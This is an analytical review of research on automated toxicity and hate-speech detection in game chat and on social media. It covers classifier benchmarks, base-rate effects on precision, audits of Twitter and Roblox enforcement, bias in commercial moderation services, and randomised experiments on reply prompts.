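The results for ToxBuster, the Ubisoft classifier that reads earlier lines of chat, vary greatly with the choice of average. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, borrowed its input layout from question-answering software, with the earlier chat in place of the question and the new line in place of the answer. The program labels only the words in the new line. If the text is too long, it drops the oldest lines first.

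ToxBuster also tags every word with who wrote it, which team that player is on, and whether the line went to the team or to everyone. It numbers the players relative to the sender of the new line, who is always player 0. This helps the program distinguish a player who keeps ranting from one who is answering somebody else.

On chat from the shooter Rainbow Six Siege, the context clearly helped:

| Input | Weighted F1 |
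|---|---|
| The new line alone | 0.774 |
| With the sender's own earlier lines | 0.789 |
| With all earlier lines the sender could see | 0.817 |
| With those lines and the facts about speakers | 0.833 |

On Dota 2, the full version raised the score only from 0.841 to 0.845. Yang and colleagues suggest that the dataset limited the gain, partly because it includes only chat addressed to everyone. The labels may have limited it more. The researchers had split CONDA's merged messages back into single lines and kept the label "explicitly toxic" only for lines that contained a word from the toxic list. Because this label depends on a word list, a program doesn't need the conversation to reproduce it.

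The weighted score of 0.833 is high largely because 68% of the lines in the Rainbow Six Siege collection are harmless. Weighting the nine classes equally gives a macro F1 of only about 0.54, calculated from the precision and recall that Yang and colleagues report for each class. The classifier did worst on threats, with a precision of 32% and a recall of 23%. The researchers also deliberately chose many matches with player reports, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary matches.

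The comparison between ToxBuster and Perspective needs similar care. The reported recall is 24% for Perspective and 84% for ToxBuster, but Perspective's figure seems to cover only toxic lines, whereas ToxBuster's also includes harmless lines, which are easier to classify. ToxBuster is very likely better at detecting toxicity in game chat, but by less than 60 points.

Yang and colleagues also read 100 lines that ToxBuster had flagged but that were labelled non-toxic, and 100 toxic lines that it had missed. Only a quarter of the flagged lines were clearly harmless. Many of the others were sexual remarks or comments about racial groups that a moderator might well want to see. Of the missed lines, 65% were missed because of misspellings and only 5% because the toxicity depended on context. At least on this sample, handling misspellings better might therefore help more than judging intent better.

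Labelled matches are expensive, and Activision has published work on using fewer of them. In *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Game Chat*, Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues (2026) added player and team markers to the text while the model was still learning the language of game chat, and used only about 100 labelled matches.

### The 2026 contest on World of Tanks chat

In 2026, 35 teams competed to classify chat messages from the online game World of Tanks by intent. The contest was part of EEUCA, an academic workshop on extracting events from text, whose *Call for workshop papers and Shared Task participation* describes the task as "intent-level toxicity detection". The data came from *GameTox* (Naseem, Shiwakoti and colleagues, 2025), which labels 53,000 messages with intents and word roles. The teams received only the labels for intent, which has six categories.

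The organisers ranked entries by macro F1, and the top three scored 0.70, 0.67 and 0.64. *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026) describes the fourth-placed entry, which scored 0.62, and gives its results for every class. That entry used Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, trained further on the contest data and on paraphrases of its rarer messages.

| Class | Training messages | Test messages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
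|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic | 34,797 | 4,351 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Insults and flaming | 5,925 | 742 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Other offensive | 1,874 | 235 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Hate and harassment | 279 | 36 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Threats | 60 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Extremism | 24 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The program distinguishes insults from harmless chat reasonably well but does poorly on most of the serious classes. It found three of the eight threats and raised seven false alarms. Its high score for extremism rests on only three messages. If it had missed one of them, its F1 for extremism would have fallen to 0.67 and its macro F1 by 0.03, more than the gap between third and fourth place. The ranking of the leading entries is therefore not very informative.

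The small number of rare messages may also explain what Pulipaka calls the "validation trap", in which some contestants' programs did well on the separate set of messages used for tuning but badly on the final test. The score of one of Pulipaka's programs fell from 0.67 to 0.47. Pulipaka thinks the annotators labelled the two sets differently. But when Pulipaka varied the share of paraphrases in the training data between 0 and 15%, the test score moved between 0.46 and 0.62 with no steady trend. The best score, at 5%, therefore looks more like luck with a few rare messages than evidence that 5% is the best setting.

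Most teams tried to make up for the missing examples. Karki, Kafle and Ghimire (2026), in *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*, took 16,225 toxic comments from the Wikipedia collection and matched their categories to the game's. This raised their simpler program's macro F1 from 0.53 to 0.55. The gain was probably small because the writing is so different. A threat on Wikipedia tends to be a complete sentence, while one in World of Tanks may be a misspelt fragment. Their main entry, RAKSHAK, was also trained on explanations written by a language model, with extra training on threats and extremism. It came seventh with 0.59.

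Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues (2026, *thaulab@EEUCA 2026*) came third by adding hand-written rules. They trained two classifiers and accepted the label when both agreed, which happened for about 94% of messages. For the rest, they used rules based on who or what a toxic word is aimed at. A toxic word counts as an insult after "you", as harmless after "I", and as other offensive language after the name of a tank or map location. "Kill that Tiger" is harmless because a Tiger is a tank, while "kill yourself" counts as a threat. Together with word statistics, the rules raised macro F1 from 0.60 to 0.64.

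Guragain and colleagues also conclude that general toxicity models fail on game chat. Their evidence is that toxic-bert, an existing model trained on online comments, scored 0.32, while an ordinary language model of the same size scored 0.54. But they retrained all of the ordinary model on World of Tanks chat and only a small final layer of toxic-bert, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from toxic-bert's earlier training. ToxBuster's results support the general conclusion better. A version trained on news comments reached an F1 of 67% on Rainbow Six Siege, compared with 85% for one trained on that game.

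### Turning a written policy into slots

A moderator can't tell from a label such as "insult" which rule a message broke. In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) made each rule in a hate speech policy an intent label, with a slot for each of the rule's conditions. The rule against dehumanisation, for example, requires a target, a protected characteristic and a dehumanising comparison.

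"Immigrants are parasites" fills all three slots because it has a target, a comparison and a characteristic that the policy protects, immigration status. "Artists are parasites" doesn't break the rule because it has no protected characteristic. Another slot records a negative stance, as when someone quotes a hateful claim to reject it. A post breaks a rule only if the stance slot is empty and all of the rule's other slots are full.

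The program reverses the order a voice assistant usually follows. It first drafts a list of the slots a post contains, then fills them with words from the post. A fixed rule then derives the intent from the filled slots. Because the slots determine the intent, a moderator who disagrees with the decision can see which slot is wrong.

Calabrese and colleagues tested their program on 3,535 posts that an earlier project's annotators had written to fool a classifier. It reached an F1 of 57% for identifying the exact intent and 75% for deciding whether a post broke any rule. RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier, reached about 80% on the second task, so producing an explanation lowered the score by around five points. The program's full set of slots and words matched the human annotation exactly for only 14% of posts. Exact matches are hard even for people, who can reasonably mark different words as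 the derogatory part and who matched each other exactly on only 22% of the harmless posts.

Some of the errors would mislead a moderator. When a post mentioned several groups, the program often identified the wrong one as the target of the abuse. It sometimes filled slots with words that were not in the post, such as "women" in a complaint about couples. It also tended to label replies that criticised someone for hate speech as abuse. A wrong explanation could be worse than none if it persuades a busy moderator.

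### Language models with written rules

Current language models can read the policy directly, so they may not need slots or training examples. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested this in autumn 2026 on four collections of English text, using models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. It also tested decision models, which take criteria in plain language and return one of a fixed set of answers. Jev was the best of these decision models on three of the collections. The table gives macro F1 for hateful versus not hateful, with the definition supplied.

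| Collection | Texts | GPT-6 Sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Test cases written by researchers | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Dynamic | Texts written to fool classifiers | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| HateXplain | Posts from Twitter and Gab | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| MHS | Comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Both models do much better on texts written for a test than on real posts. Invented examples tend to be clear cases, and whoever wrote them had a definition in mind. Some of these collections may also have been in the models' training data. A platform should expect results closer to those in the bottom half of the table.

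On HateCheck, Jev cost about 3 cents per thousand texts and typically responded in 0.3 seconds, compared with about $1.18 and 1.4 seconds for GPT-6 Sol. At these prices, a game company could afford to run a decision model on every line of chat.

Supplying the definition did not consistently help. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven models with and without it on the four collections. In these 28 comparisons, the definition clearly improved agreement with the labels eight times and clearly reduced it eight times. It changed up to 28% of a model's answers. CoPE, a model built specifically to apply a supplied policy, agreed less with the labels on three of the four collections when given the definition. GPT-6 Sol and Luna were not tested this way, so the results may not hold for the most capable models.

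Detailed rules did help in the Bluesky tests, probably because the researchers judged the posts under the same rules they gave the models. In older datasets, annotators may have relied more on their own sense of what is hateful than on the official definition, so a model that applies the definition faithfully can score lower.

Paschalides and colleagues also split the definitions into separate questions, much as Calabrese and colleagues split their policy into slots. On the three collections other than HateCheck, this clearly helped in 6 of 30 comparisons and hurt in 11. The definition for Dynamic covers only intentional abuse, so one of its questions was whether the abuse was intentional. A small model called Laya often answered that hateful texts were not intentional, and the share of hateful texts it caught fell from 55% to 28%.

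The decision models were much better at identifying which group a hateful text targeted than at identifying the type of conduct, such as a threat or a derogatory remark. All of them scored above 0.92 on the target group, while the best score on the type of conduct was 0.54. The comparison is a little unfair because some types were rare, but an operator would still be unwise to let such a model decide alone which messages are threats.

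These tests covered hate speech. For game chat, Pulipaka tested GPT-4o-mini on World of Tanks messages without training it on them. It got a macro F1 of 0.41, compared with 0.62 for the trained Llama model. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of how well GPT-6 Sol would do.

### What the intent classes measure

*Tackling Online Abuse* (2019), a survey of detection methods, proposed that an explainable system should establish whether abuse was intended, to distinguish it from sarcasm and humour. In most benchmarks, the intent classes instead sort abuse by how open it is, whom it targets or which rule it breaks, and none of the benchmarks has a class for banter.

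CONDA comes closest to labelling intent. Its annotators read the earlier messages and could mark a swear word as harmless if the player was cheering after a good game. But under the instructions for explicit toxicity, they didn't need to consider context, and "noob" was given as an example of a word that people use to insult others. If one friend calls another a noob, the natural label is therefore explicit toxicity. The same message would be an insult in the World of Tanks contest, but it would break no rule under the hate speech policy, because being bad at a game is not a protected characteristic.

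The boundaries between kinds of abuse are not very clear either. Karki and colleagues illustrate the contest's threat class with "hope your family die in fire", in which the sender makes a vicious wish but does not say they will do anything. Their example of other offensive language is a message telling a "stuopid red player" to learn to play, which most people would call an insult. This ambiguity probably helps explain why programs confuse the classes.

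Guragain and colleagues found 340 messages that had received different labels in different World of Tanks matches, which make up 17.3% of the training data. They see this as evidence that meaning depends on the match, especially on the line between playful and real insults. The figure overstates the problem, because more than a third of the affected data consists of "gg" (good game), which annotators labelled non-toxic 99.9% of the time. "Wtf" is a better example, since annotators labelled 77% of its uses "other offensive" and 22% non-toxic, but the labels alone don't show whether the situations differed or the annotators were inconsistent.

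A high score on such a benchmark shows that a program reproduces its annotators' labeling habits, not that it understands the messages. When the task was to separate hateful, offensive and normal posts in HateXplain, GPT-6 Sol had a macro F1 of 0.60. A simple program that counts words and letter sequences scored 0.64 after training on HateXplain's own labels. The simple program probably did better because it learned how these particular annotators separated hateful from offensive language, rather than because word counts capture the difference better than GPT-6 Sol does.

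Models with equal scores can also behave very differently. Calabrese and colleagues trained RoBERTa five times, changing only the random starting point. Two of the copies had the same F1, 80.74%. On separate test sentences that mention a group in a positive way, one copy was right 63% of the time and the other only 23%, because it treated most mentions of a group as hateful. F1 would have given a platform no basis for choosing between them, although the second copy would have been much worse for the people the policy was supposed to protect.

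Benchmarks are more useful for comparing versions of one system on the same messages, as in the test of ToxBuster with and without earlier chat, than for choosing a system. For that choice, Paschalides and colleagues recommend trying the system on a sample labelled under the platform's own policy. If the policy depends on the sender's purpose, the sample would need to include the same words sent by friends and by strangers, with labels based partly on what the players involved said about the messages.

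## Tests on real traffic: how many flags are wrong and how much is missed

Suppose a community sends 1,000,000 messages, of which 2,900 (0.29%) are hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of the hateful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Hateful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,610 | 9,971 | 12,581 |
| Not flagged | 290 | 987,129 | 987,419 |
| Total | 2,900 | 997,100 | 1,000,000 |

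Of the 12,581 flags, 2,610 are correct, a precision of about 21%, so roughly four flags in five are wrong. On a test collection where 32% of messages are abusive, as in the Dota 2 chat, the same classifier would have a precision of about 98%.

For half of its flags to be right in this community, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 380 acceptable messages. For nine in ten to be right, the limit would be about one in 3,400. Most benchmarks are too small to measure error rates that low. The World of Tanks contest had 4,351 non-toxic test messages, and a classifier at the one-in-3,400 limit would wrongly flag only one or two of them.

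### Hateful tweets that stayed online

The 0.29% figure comes from Twitter. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. They drew 45,000 tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is Twitter's main language, 540,000 in total. They chose two thirds of these at random. For the rest, tweets with more likes, replies and shares were more likely to be chosen.

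Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. They called a tweet hateful if it attacked a group that Twitter's policy protected, such as a religion or nationality, and offensive if it contained insults or swearing without such a target. The random tweets in the eight languages included 706 hateful ones. The share of hateful tweets ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French, and was 0.19% in English. The classifier in the example would therefore have a precision of about 35% on French tweets and 15% on English ones.

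Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the hateful tweets. Either Twitter or the author had deleted the other 11.8%, but the data don't show which. Harmless tweets disappear too, so Tonneau and colleagues compared hateful tweets with others in the same language and from similar accounts. The hateful ones were at most about three percentage points more likely to be gone. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content.

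Twitter also doesn't seem to have prioritised the worst cases. Of 60 tweets that threatened or called for violence against a group, 12 (20%) were gone, the same rate as for other hateful tweets. With so few tweets, a difference of less than 15 percentage points could easily go undetected. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were no more likely to disappear than those that only one had called hateful.

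The evidence on suspensions is less clear. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of other users. These rates are nearly equal mainly because it suspended 27% of the other users in the Arabic sample. In six of the eight languages, it suspended the hateful users more often, for example 9.4% against 3.7% in French. In one of the study's statistical models, posting hate had no effect on suspension, while in another it raised the odds by about 70%.

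These figures measure enforcement rather than detection, since Twitter's software may have flagged many tweets that nobody acted on. They also leave out tweets that Twitter removed in the first ten minutes, before the researchers' data source captured them. Tonneau and colleagues think such early removals were rare, because they searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that openly call for killing members of a group and found five genuine cases. This is weak evidence, because finding some tweets still up doesn't show how many had already been removed.

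The researchers searched for phrases that they considered unambiguous, yet only 5 of the 90 matching tweets were violent hate. A keyword filter that deleted every tweet containing one of these phrases would have been wrong 17 times out of 18.

### How well public classifiers find hate in random tweets

Tonneau and colleagues then ran publicly available classifiers on the random tweets to see whether software could have done better. They measured average precision, a classifier's precision averaged over every level of recall as the flag threshold falls. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that ranks tweets at random scores about the base rate, which is 0.003 here.

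Perspective did best in every language, using its score for attacks on identity, but its average precision was only 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.12 in German and 0.11 in English. In Turkish, which Perspective does not support, it was 0.02. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. The English figure is quite uncertain because it is based on 58 hateful tweets.

GPT-5.1, a language model that OpenAI released in late 2025, caught a large share of the hate but with very low precision. This may be partly because the model was instructed to count even "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group as hate, whereas the annotators were looking for direct attacks. Some of the flags scored as wrong may therefore be correct under the broader definition the model was given.

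*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same day of Twitter, compares results on random tweets with benchmark scores. Its definition of hate is broader and also covers attacks on political groups. By that definition, 0.7% of tweets were hateful. The table gives Perspective's average precision, in percent, on HateCheck's hand-written test cases, on collections that other researchers had labelled, and on random tweets.

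| Language | HateCheck | Existing collections | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 59 | 10 |
| German | 96 | 54 | 19 |
| Spanish | 96 | 51 | 34 |
| French | 97 | 40 | 38 |
| Portuguese | 95 | 31 | 15 |
| Arabic | 90 | 19 | 10 |

Some of the fall from left to right is because hate is rarer in random tweets. But hate was also rare among French tweets, and Perspective did almost as well on them as on the existing collections.

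The amount of offensive language probably explains much of the difference between languages. In French, offensive tweets were 2.5 times as common as hateful ones, while in Portuguese they were 19 times as common. Classifiers often confuse the two because both contain swearing and aggression. In the 2026 study, 38% of the top 0.5% of tweets by hate score were offensive, averaged across languages.

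Other wrong flags were on tweets that quoted hate without endorsing it. One user asked whether the person who had called Ukrainians "subhumans" was a political scientist. Some tweets would have been hateful with a few letters changed, and some were replies that nobody could judge without seeing the tweet they answered.

A game company probably bans insults as well as hate, so it would count many of these mistakes, such as flags for swearing, as correct. Its base rate of violations would also be higher. The Twitter figures are therefore a poor estimate of precision for a general rule against abuse, but they are a reason for caution about flags in narrow categories such as hate or threats, especially if they lead to heavier penalties.

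The hate that classifiers missed was more often about politics or gender, and annotators disagreed about it more often. *HateDay* also found that classifiers did better in languages and countries where the targets in existing labelled data more closely matched those of real hate. The correlation was 0.76, but across only 12 languages and countries. Having more labelled data didn't seem to help. English has the most, but little of it is about political hate, which may explain the poor results in English.

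These results come from one day on one platform, and from public classifiers that saw only the text of each tweet, whereas Twitter also had the conversation and the user's history. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-5.1, but because abuse is rare, many of their flags are still likely to be wrong. Gemini 3.5's results on Bluesky imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of acceptable posts and caught 67% of unsafe ones. If those rates carried over to a platform where 0.29% of messages are hateful, about 11% of its flags would be correct.

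### Ranking tweets for human review

A classifier that is too inaccurate to justify punishing anyone can still save moderators a lot of reading. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets were in the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. In the community with a million messages, moderators who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in every 22 they read, compared with one in 345 if they read messages in random order.

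To estimate how much moderation this would buy, the researchers simulated a review system:

1. The best classifier for each language gives every tweet a hate score between 0 and 1.
2. The system combines this score with the likes, replies, retweets and quotes that the tweet received in its first ten minutes: priority = hate score × log(1 + early engagement). The logarithm stops a few viral tweets from crowding out everything else.
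3. Moderators start with the highest priority and work down. Three people read each tweet, and each person reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day.
4. Every hateful tweet they reach counts as removed. The result is the share of all early engagement with hateful tweets that went to the removed ones.

Twitter's owner reported how many moderators it had for six of the languages in 2023, and the researchers assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate. With that staff, the system would have prevented 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets on average, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

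Preventing 80% across all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, or roughly $400 million. If one person read each tweet, and read twice as fast, the cost would fall to 1.3% of revenue. Moderation in German alone would cost about $21 million under the original assumptions, while the maximum fine under the German law of the time was €50 million.

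These figures are for preventing engagement with hateful tweets, which costs less than finding the tweets themselves. Two thirds of the hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, and the top 11% got 80% of the engagement. Reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets, regardless of engagement, would cost 16.6% of revenue.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. They are probably right that more moderators would remove much more hate, but their simulation makes this look easier than it would be. It ranks tweets partly by their early engagement and measures success by that same engagement. Real moderators can only prevent engagement that comes after they read a tweet, so the system would have to predict which tweets will spread.

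The simulation also assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet, although the trained annotators agreed only moderately (chance-corrected agreement of 0.50). It doesn't count the acceptable tweets that moderators would remove by mistake. On the other hand, three readers per tweet is more than most platforms use, and a platform's private data should allow a better ranking.

The comparison with fines is less persuasive because a company weighs its costs against the fine it expects to pay, not the legal maximum. German law already required Twitter to remove illegal content, yet hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages.

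### What gets past Roblox's chat filter

A chat filter in a game can act before anyone sees a message. Roblox, a gaming platform with many child users, replaces text with hash signs if it appears to break the platform's rules. Roblox monitors about 6 billion chat messages a day, according to ESA, the trade association of the US video game industry. If its filter masked one harmless message in a thousand, it would wrongly mask about 6 million a day.

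Outside researchers can't download Roblox chat, so Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded video of the chat window for *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. They joined public servers in four popular games, in versions for ages 9 and up and ages 13 and up. Software read the text from 336 hours of video, and it recovered 92% of the messages when checked against hand-typed transcripts. This gave them 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked all or part of 88,273 messages (4.3%).

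To find harmful messages, the researchers divided the chat into blocks of 50 lines and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, label each block. They had first tested the model on 2,000 blocks they had labelled by hand. It caught 71% of the unsafe blocks, but only 31% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe.

In the full collection, the model labelled 5,208 of 38,856 blocks "absolutely unsafe". (The paper elsewhere gives the number of unsafe conversations as 7,254.) Kaushik and colleagues read 440 of the flagged blocks and confirmed 322, or 73%. They confirmed 51 of 60 blocks flagged for bullying but only 39 of 80 flagged for sexual content.

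The confirmed blocks contained insults, racial abuse, threats, sexual messages and requests for personal information. Some looked like grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them. Roblox usually masked common swear words, but the messages around a masked word often made the meaning obvious. Users often reworded masked messages until they got through.

The most important finding is that filters can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. In one exchange, a player wrote that they wanted to see another player, who replied with details about the cars outside their home. One of them then asked about an address. Roblox masked the next message, but the rest of the conversation stayed visible, including a wish to meet that day. A filter could reasonably pass most of these lines one at a time, but a moderator who read them together would want to step in immediately.

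Kaushik and colleagues infer from such cases that Roblox's filter fails because it judges each message on its own. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by giving one classifier the same messages both individually and as whole conversations. Their own model read whole conversations, but about two thirds of its flags on the hand-labelled blocks were wrong. A company could still use such flags to choose conversations for trained staff to read, since missing a case of grooming is much worse than reading a harmless chat.

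We can't tell from the audit what share of harmful messages gets past the filter. The researchers were looking for kinds of failure rather than counting them, so they chose blocks to read by category and stopped when they saw no new patterns. They also couldn't see the masked text, so nobody outside Roblox knows how many of the 88,273 masked messages were harmless.

Some of their own judgements are debatable too. They list "HELP IM DYING" as an example of self-harm, but in a game it could easily come from a player whose character is about to die.

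Al Shouk (2026) reports in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* that Roblox can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats. The audit doesn't contradict this. "Up to" suggests a best case, and missing 2% of a very large number of attempts still leaves many undetected. A conversation may also gradually reveal where a child lives without any single message counting as an attempt.

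### Whose messages the software gets wrong

Many companies buy moderation software instead of building it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 with about five million queries, using four collections of labelled text that each had equal numbers of hateful and acceptable examples. The table shows results for Civil Comments, which contains long and mostly explicit comments, and for the posts from *Social Bias Frames*, where much of the hate is only implied.

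| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | *Social Bias Frames*: acceptable text flagged | *Social Bias Frames*: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
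| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

Perspective's 3.3% is the lowest rate of wrong flags in the table, but it would still be far too high for automatic penalties. If 0.29% of messages were hateful, only about 6.5% of the messages Perspective flagged would be hateful at these error rates. Live traffic might well be harder, because the researchers used only comments from Civil Comments on which all the annotators had agreed.

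To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues measured how often each service gave a hateful comment a higher score than an acceptable one. For each group, half of the comments were about that group and half came from the whole collection. A service that guessed would be right 50% of the time. These are the results on Civil Comments:

| Comments about | Amazon | Perspective | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google |
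|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ people | 85% | 86% | 72% | 60% | 60% |
| Black people | 86% | 87% | 73% | 58% | 66% |
| Muslims | 89% | 89% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| Jewish people | 91% | 93% | 77% | 67% | 58% |
| Asian people | 92% | 91% | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| Women | 95% | 94% | 79% | 73% | 61% |
| Latinx people | 95% | 98% | 87% | 64% | 73% |
| Disabled people | 96% | 95% | 83% | 67% | 45% |

The three most accurate services did worst on comments about LGBTQIA+ and Black people. But this varied by dataset, and on HateXplain, Amazon's and OpenAI's services did better on posts about LGBTQIA+ people than on posts about any other group. So a company can't assume that errors in its own community will be most common for the same group as in a published test.

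The worst single result came from Google's service on ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements. It flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were acceptable, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

Differences like these could arise because the comments about one group happen to be harder to classify. Hartmann and colleagues therefore also changed only the word for the group in a sentence, for example by replacing a minority's name with the majority's. On average, using "gay" instead of the majority term raised the hate score by 0.24. With a flag threshold of 0.7, that is enough to get a harmless sentence with a score of 0.5 flagged. The effect was much smaller for most other groups, and words for Latinx people often got lower scores than words for white people. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

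This experiment is the better evidence of bias because only the group words in the sentence change. An operator could easily repeat it by taking a few hundred harmless messages from its own chat, swapping the group words and counting how many messages cross its threshold.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, can also lead to wrong flags. Hartmann and colleagues read 928 texts that a service had wrongly flagged and sorted them by the likely reason. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of the wrong flags from OpenAI's service, 6% from Amazon's and none from Perspective or Google's service. Dialects, including African American English, accounted for 1% to 7%, and speech that argued against hate for 6% to 9%. Neutral sentences that only mentioned a group usually accounted for more, up to 27%.

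These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates. If only a few texts in a collection are in dialect, dialect can cause only a few of the errors, even if a service flags nearly all of those texts. The percentages therefore don't show how often the software flags acceptable messages in African American English, which is what a speaker of that dialect would want to know. Sorting the errors was also partly a matter of opinion. The two researchers who did it had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61, and they judged that 2% to 13% of the texts each service had "wrongly" flagged were hateful after all.

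Classifier performance also varies by language. In *HateDay*, the best classifiers had an average precision of 23% on random tweets in European languages and 9% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Al Shouk reports that Roblox still has no effective tools for Arabic chat and has responded by switching chat off in the United Arab Emirates. This prevents abuse in chat but also silences every player who would have behaved well.

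The people classifiers wrongly flag are often the people they fail to protect. Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026), in *Take the Power Back*, argue that users should therefore control more of the filtering themselves, because they often know when a slur is friendly or a post is arguing against hate. In three rounds, they surveyed 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech. The activists particularly wanted filters for comments and algorithmic feeds, and wanted to be able to check and reverse what a filter had done.

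Personal filters would help with borderline messages, since a reader who is comfortable with a reclaimed slur could choose to see it. They do less for the writer, because readers' settings can't restore a message the platform has already deleted, and each wrong flag may still count toward a penalty.

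## Randomised experiments on prompts and warnings

A wrong flag does much less harm if it leads only to a message to the sender, either a prompt before posting or a warning after an offence. Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor have all introduced prompts.

Prompts and warnings should work for different reasons. A prompt interrupts someone who has angrily typed an insult during an argument, and a pause of a few seconds gives them a chance to see that they will regret posting it. A warning changes what people expect to happen if they carry on. For it to work, they have to notice it, understand it, believe that the penalty is both likely and unpleasant, and know how to avoid that penalty.

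Randomised experiments can test whether prompts and warnings improve behaviour. Researchers randomly choose which users receive a message, so the groups should otherwise be alike. If the users who received the message go on to behave better than those who didn't, the message is the likely reason.

### Twitter's prompt to reconsider a reply

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, report an experiment on 219,052 Twitter users that ran for six weeks from late February 2021. Twitter employed all three researchers at the time and paid for the work. The experiment worked like this:

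1. A user writes a reply in English to somebody else and clicks "Reply".
2. Twitter's classifier estimates how likely the text is to contain harmful content such as threats, sexual harassment or personal attacks. The reply qualifies if it reaches the flag threshold and the user has had fewer than two prompts that day.
3. The first time a user writes a qualifying reply, the system puts them in one of two groups at random, and they stay there.
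4. In the control group, the reply goes out as normal. In the other group, a prompt shows the user their text and asks whether they want to review it. They can send it unchanged, edit it or delete it.

Before the experiment, the researchers checked the classifier's selections by having five people judge each of 1,929 qualifying replies alongside the tweet it answered. For 95% of the replies, a majority said the reply was toxic. Public classifiers did far worse when Tonneau and colleagues tested them on random tweets, but that test was for hate against protected groups, which is much rarer than rudeness. The researchers' check covered only flagged replies, so it doesn't show how many offensive replies the classifier missed.

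Users sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. The table shows the averages per user over the six weeks.

| | Control group | Prompted group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies sent | 6.20 | 5.80 | −6.4% |
| All replies sent | 198.79 | 201.47 | +1.3% |
| Tweets deleted after posting | 17.96 | 18.02 | +0.3% |

Only the first difference is too large to be due to chance, and the true fall is probably between 4% and 9%. The second row should reassure anyone worried that prompts silence people, because it rules out a drop in total replies of much more than 1%.

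Users cancelled or revised 31% of prompted replies, but that figure overstates the effect because many revisions didn't make the reply less offensive. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals and found that 37 were less offensive, three were worse and 60 were about as offensive as before. Those 60 included 23 with no real change and 18 in which the user had only masked a swear word, for example with asterisks. About one prompt in six led to a cancelled or less offensive reply, as Twitter intended.

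The masked words also make the effect harder to measure, because the classifier that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive replies. A reply is no more polite when a swear word is changed to "f\*\*\*", but the classifier may no longer count it. If it missed every reply of this kind, masking would account for about a fifth of the measured fall. Users may also have learned to mask words from the start to avoid the prompt, which nobody measured. But a cancelled reply never reaches anyone, however the classifier would have classified it. The prompt therefore very likely reduced offensive replies, though perhaps by less than 6.4%.

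### How much of the effect lasted

Katsaros and colleagues conclude that the prompt also changed what users wrote later. In the control group, 9,450 users wrote at least five qualifying replies, compared with 8,232 in the prompted group, which is 12.9% fewer. (Their text puts the difference at 20%, but their own table doesn't support that.)

The published averages allow a rough breakdown of the fall of 0.40 offensive replies per user. Prompted users each wrote 0.12 fewer qualifying replies than the control group. They also cancelled 0.17 and revised about 0.15 into replies that a separate group of annotators did not call toxic. These add up to 0.44, close to the measured fall, so roughly three quarters of the effect came from users cancelling or revising replies when prompted. The remaining quarter may not reflect a change in attitude either, since cancelling one insult can end an argument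 that would have produced several more.

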